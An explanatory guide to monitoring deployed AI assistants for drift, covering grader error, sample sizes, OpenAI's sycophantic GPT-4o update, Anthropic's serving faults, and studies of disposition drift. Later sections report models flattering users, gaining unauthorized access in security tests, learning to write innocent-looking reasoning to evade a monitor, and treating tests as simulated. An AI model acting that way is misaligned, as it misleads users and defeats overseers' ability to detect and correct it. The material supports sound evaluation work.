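Husain and Shankar teach this reading and sorting as error analysis. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide by four employees of the consultancy Thoughtworks, starts instead from a ready-made list of 15 failures in five categories. It argues that without such a list, engineers test only for the failures they happen to think of. But a general list can't include failures specific to one shop, such as an assistant sending customers to a branch that has closed. The shop can read its own conversations first, then use the list to look for failures it missed.

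Badagi and colleagues also warn that a model may answer correctly even when its search returned the wrong pages. The grader should therefore see the retrieved passages and tool calls as well as the reply.

The shop has to sample conversations at random if it wants to estimate how often the assistant fails. Conversations that ended in a complaint are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but their number also depends on how easy it is to complain. If the shop adds a thumbs-down button, complaints will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed.

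### People revise their criteria as they grade

Shankar and others (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people revise their criteria after first writing them. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a task and writes several possible checks for each one, either as short programs or as instructions for a grading model. The user grades some outputs by hand, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

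Users needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs a person had seen, so they could not have been written beforehand. This *criteria drift* makes quality charts hard to interpret.

The shop should therefore save its samples, record which version of the criteria produced each grade, and regrade an old sample whenever the criteria change. Reviewers can also become more lenient. A reviewer who has read hundreds of flattering replies may stop noticing the flattery, and would then give old conversations better grades too. A second reader who hasn't seen the recent replies can help catch this.

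### Graders that change

A language model can grade thousands of conversations for little money, but its provider can update it like any other hosted model. In a talk at the 2025 AI Engineer Summit, a speaker named Sharma described a team that had not used a stable version of its grading model, so when the model changed, the same test case could get different verdicts. Sharma also described a grader that was wrong from the start because it looked for matching keywords. Its scores were reassuring while users complained that the answers didn't fit their requests.

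Some invented figures show how much damage a changed grader can do. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly fails. Then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 5% of conversations fail, and the grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 3% of good conversations. It then reports a failure rate of 0.80 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or 6.85%. If the grader's provider releases an update that raises the share of good conversations wrongly failed from 3% to 5%, the reported rate rises to 8.75%, though the assistant hasn't changed. With the old grader, a real rise in failures from 5% to 7% would have raised the reported rate less, to 8.4%.

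The shop also needs people to grade some conversations so that it can estimate s and f. A single agreement figure is misleading when failures are rare. If 5% of conversations fail, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. The shop should instead calculate s from the conversations that people failed and f from those they passed. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten failures, so the shop should add failures it found earlier.

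The shop can then use these human grades to detect grader drift. It pins the grader's version where it can, and has the grader mark the same few hundred conversations again before each new sample. If the new marks differ from the earlier ones by more than they usually vary between runs, the grader has changed.

Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a grader doesn't have to be more capable than the model it grades when the aim is to detect change, because the grader's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after. This is right when nothing has changed, since even a poor grader will then report no difference on average. But a real change will look smaller than it is. In the example, a rise of 2 points shows up as 1.5. A grader's error rates can also depend on the style of a reply. If a new version of the assistant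 writes more confidently, an unchanged grader may miss more of its mistakes.

Human graders are imperfect too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants scored ChatGPT's replies to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. Their scores for eight behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each research assistant agreed more closely with the language model GPT-5 than with the other research assistant. The main findings were the same whichever grader the researchers used, so moderate disagreement over single replies need not invalidate a comparison of averages.

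### How many conversations to grade

If the failure rate was p₁ in one period and p₂ in the next, the number of conversations to grade in each period is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004, or about 2,200.

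| Rise in the failure rate | Conversations to grade in each period |
|---|---|
| From 5% to 10% | 430 |
| From 5% to 7% | 2,200 |
| From 5% to 6% | 8,200 |
| From 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

Grading 2,200 conversations at two minutes each takes a person 73 hours, so a small team can detect a doubling of the failure rate by hand but will usually need an automatic grader to detect smaller increases. Because the grader above catches only 80% of failures and wrongly fails 3% of good conversations, using it to detect the rise from 5% to 7% takes more conversations, about 4,700 per period. If the shop has graded enough earlier conversations to know that its normal rate is 5%, about 1,000 new ones are enough, assuming an accurate grader.

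The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Several replies to one customer are not independent, so the shop should count each conversation as one case. Kaplan asked models the same questions in six wordings and found that the similarity of the answers increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold.

#### Behaviour too rare for a random sample

Suppose the assistant reveals another customer's address in one conversation out of 10,000. A sample of 1,000 graded conversations has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one such leak. The shop would have to grade about 30,000 conversations to raise that chance to 95%. With 2,000 customers a day, such a leak would happen about six times a month.

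Searching every conversation for a telltale sign works better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out some transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

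A random sample of a million of those transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. The two-stage search worked because using the internet leaves a trace that a simple program can find. The shop could similarly search every reply for addresses that don't belong to the customer. Flattery or bad advice leaves no such trace, and a filter for either would miss some cases, with no easy way to count how many.

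### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests is called *sycophancy*.

OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains why the checks before release hadn't stopped the update.

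Most of those checks had gone well. Tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the model.

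Those figures were weaker evidence than they seemed. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, so OpenAI was judging the model partly by ratings it had just trained the model to get. A music service would have a similar problem if it ranked songs by clicks and then counted the clicks as proof of a good ranking.

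In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, it added that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI said it spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, but did not say which of these first revealed the problem.

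OpenAI hasn't published the figures, so we can only infer which dashboard signals could have caught the update. A data drift test would probably have shown nothing, because users were asking for the same things. Speed and error rates would have been normal, and thumbs-up ratings might well have improved. A count of phrases such as "great question" might have risen, but someone could have read that as a friendlier tone, since one aim of the update was to improve the model's personality.

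The best signal would have been a sample of conversations graded on a question such as "Does the reply endorse a plan or belief that it should have questioned?" If the share of such replies had risen from 10% to 20%, about 200 conversations with each version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise. OpenAI could have graded that many during the A/B test, before most users received the update, but it had no such question to grade them on. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

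### Three faults at Anthropic

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. This time the cause was the serving software. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September.

| Fault | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
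| A wrong setting made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and errors in code |
| A software bug sometimes discarded the likeliest token | From 25 August; fixes on 4 and 12 September | Erratic quality in Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably in some replies from two other models |

The third fault already existed, but a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden it. In August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause of that problem, and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.

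Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), the company says this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". For example, a programming test that checks only the finished code would pass a model that made a mistake and then corrected it, though the user would have waited longer and paid for more tokens. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

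Users noticed the problem first. By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. On its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. The reports were hard to interpret because a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, while others had no trouble. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change in how the system distributed requests.

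Todd Underwood warned in 2021 that the public often detects such incidents first. By 2025 he was Anthropic's head of reliability, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his apology for "a rough summer".

Detecting each fault would have required a different signal, though this too is inference. The stray characters were the easiest to catch, since a short program can count replies that contain an alphabet the customer didn't use. Any deployer could have run that check, and Anthropic has since added a similar one to its release process.

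An overall quality score would have been a poor way to find the misrouted requests. If 5% of normal replies fail and 10% of misrouted ones do, the overall failure rate is 5.04% when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and only 5.8% when 16% are. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.8% would take about 12,500 graded conversations per period. Comparing the two groups of servers would take 430 from each. Better still, Anthropic could have counted how many ordinary requests reached the long-input servers, which requires no grading. Only the provider could have used either method, because deployers can't see which server handles their requests.

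The bug that discarded tokens was the hardest to detect. It appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as which operations had run just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Repeating a set of prompts on each type of hardware might have revealed that one type gave different answers.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. In spring 2026 users again noticed a decline before the company could reproduce it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product around the model:

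- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers, to reduce long waits.
- On 26 March it released code that should have deleted old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop.

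The shoe shop could make any of these mistakes, because none of them involved the model's weights. On a chart of reply length, the April instruction would even have looked like a success, because it was meant to shorten replies.

These cases can't show how often tests miss faults. Companies rarely publish accounts of faults they caught before anyone complained, so most published incidents are ones the tests missed.

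### Measuring a change in disposition

A change in whether a model refuses dangerous requests or accepts correction matters more than a clumsy answer. Kaplan calls stable tendencies like these *dispositions* and asks how small a change in them a test can reliably detect.

Kaplan wrote 30 questions to test whether a model seeks more power or resources than its task needs, and another 30 to test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from a standard test set. Another language model judged whether each answer was *aligned*, meaning acceptable. Every version of a model answered everything twice, so Kaplan could measure how much the results differed when nothing had changed.

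Kaplan created drift of a known strength by training two small open models further on 6,000 medical questions. For some versions of the models, all the answers in the training data were correct, and for others between 1% and 100% were subtly harmful. Kaplan then compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers.

The smallest detectable change depended on the model. On the 30 questions about self-interest, it was a fall of about 3 percentage points when the model gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. On the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a team that finds "no change in refusals" on a set that small could be missing a large change. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would help more than improving the grader.

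The table shows how far the share of aligned answers on self-interest fell, in percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it both with and without this step. Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning step.

| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, with reasoning | Qwen, without reasoning | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | – |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | – |
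| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave far worse answers at 50% and 75%. In a separate run at 75%, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall from 21 points to 5. Less than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so deliberate concealment did not seem to explain the better answers. The gap between reasoning on and off may exist because the training examples contained no reasoning, and so mainly changed how the model answers directly.

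A deployer who tests an assistant with full reasoning and then reduces the reasoning to save money may therefore be running a configuration the test didn't cover. Anthropic reduced Claude Code's reasoning in March 2026, though this harmed the quality of its work, not the model's disposition.

An earlier trial by Kaplan shows that a single overall score can hide a change in one tendency. The fully harmful training produced no clear change in the combined score for seven tendencies, but the self-interest score on its own fell by about 18 points.

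The method is more careful than most, but the evidence is narrow. Both models are small, Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, and the test did not include any provider's update. The check on the grader was also limited. Kaplan labelled 20 replies, and an AI assistant labelled the same 20 and 40 more.

### The same model name two months apart

Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test of a live model, gpt-5-chat-latest, which is an alias for the GPT-5 model behind ChatGPT. In 14 conversations of 20 turns each, a second language model played a user who, for example, was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed signs of mania. A dated snapshot of GPT-5 scored each reply for four helpful behaviours, including disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, including flattery and treating a delusion as true.

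In mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by roughly ten to one. In early October, the model had the same name, but the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o, tested in the same way, had hardly changed between the two dates. A change in the simulated user or the grader is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal, although 14 conversations is a small sample.

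The change that Kirgis and colleagues found shows that a safety score for an alias should be reported with the date of the test. They conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if behaviour can change this much from one day to the next. That is too strong, because their own repeated test detected the change, which in this case was for the better.

Their other comparisons affect how the shoe shop should collect its sample. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often on ChatGPT's website as it did when the researchers sent requests directly to the model, so the shop should grade conversations from its own site. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when the user had gone further into the delusion. Someone grading only opening replies would have overestimated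 how often GPT-4o suggested help and underestimated how often GPT-5 did.

### Good scores, bad conduct

A measure of a model's behaviour can improve even when the behaviour doesn't. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalized a model during training whenever another model detected misbehaviour from its written reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked innocent but kept misbehaving.

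Models may also recognize tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a UK AI Security Institute test in which an Anthropic model attacked a real software project. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they realized they were being tested. A sample of live conversations is less exposed to this problem than a set of test prompts, because real customers' messages don't read like tests.

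Another approach is to measure activity inside the network instead of grading its answers. Kaplan did this for Qwen, using published code that detects patterns associated with traits such as power-seeking. The power-seeking reading rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data, reaching 71% of its full shift when three-quarters of the answers were harmful. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers on self-interest any worse. The reading, like a data drift alarm, therefore indicated that something had changed but not whether the change was harmful.

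Anthropic already uses such methods on live models. Its interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that some monitors the company runs in production are based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The shoe shop can't take such readings because it has no access to the provider's weights. Kaplan suggests that outsiders can learn much of the same information by testing a model with its reasoning switched off, which the shop can do if its provider offers that setting.
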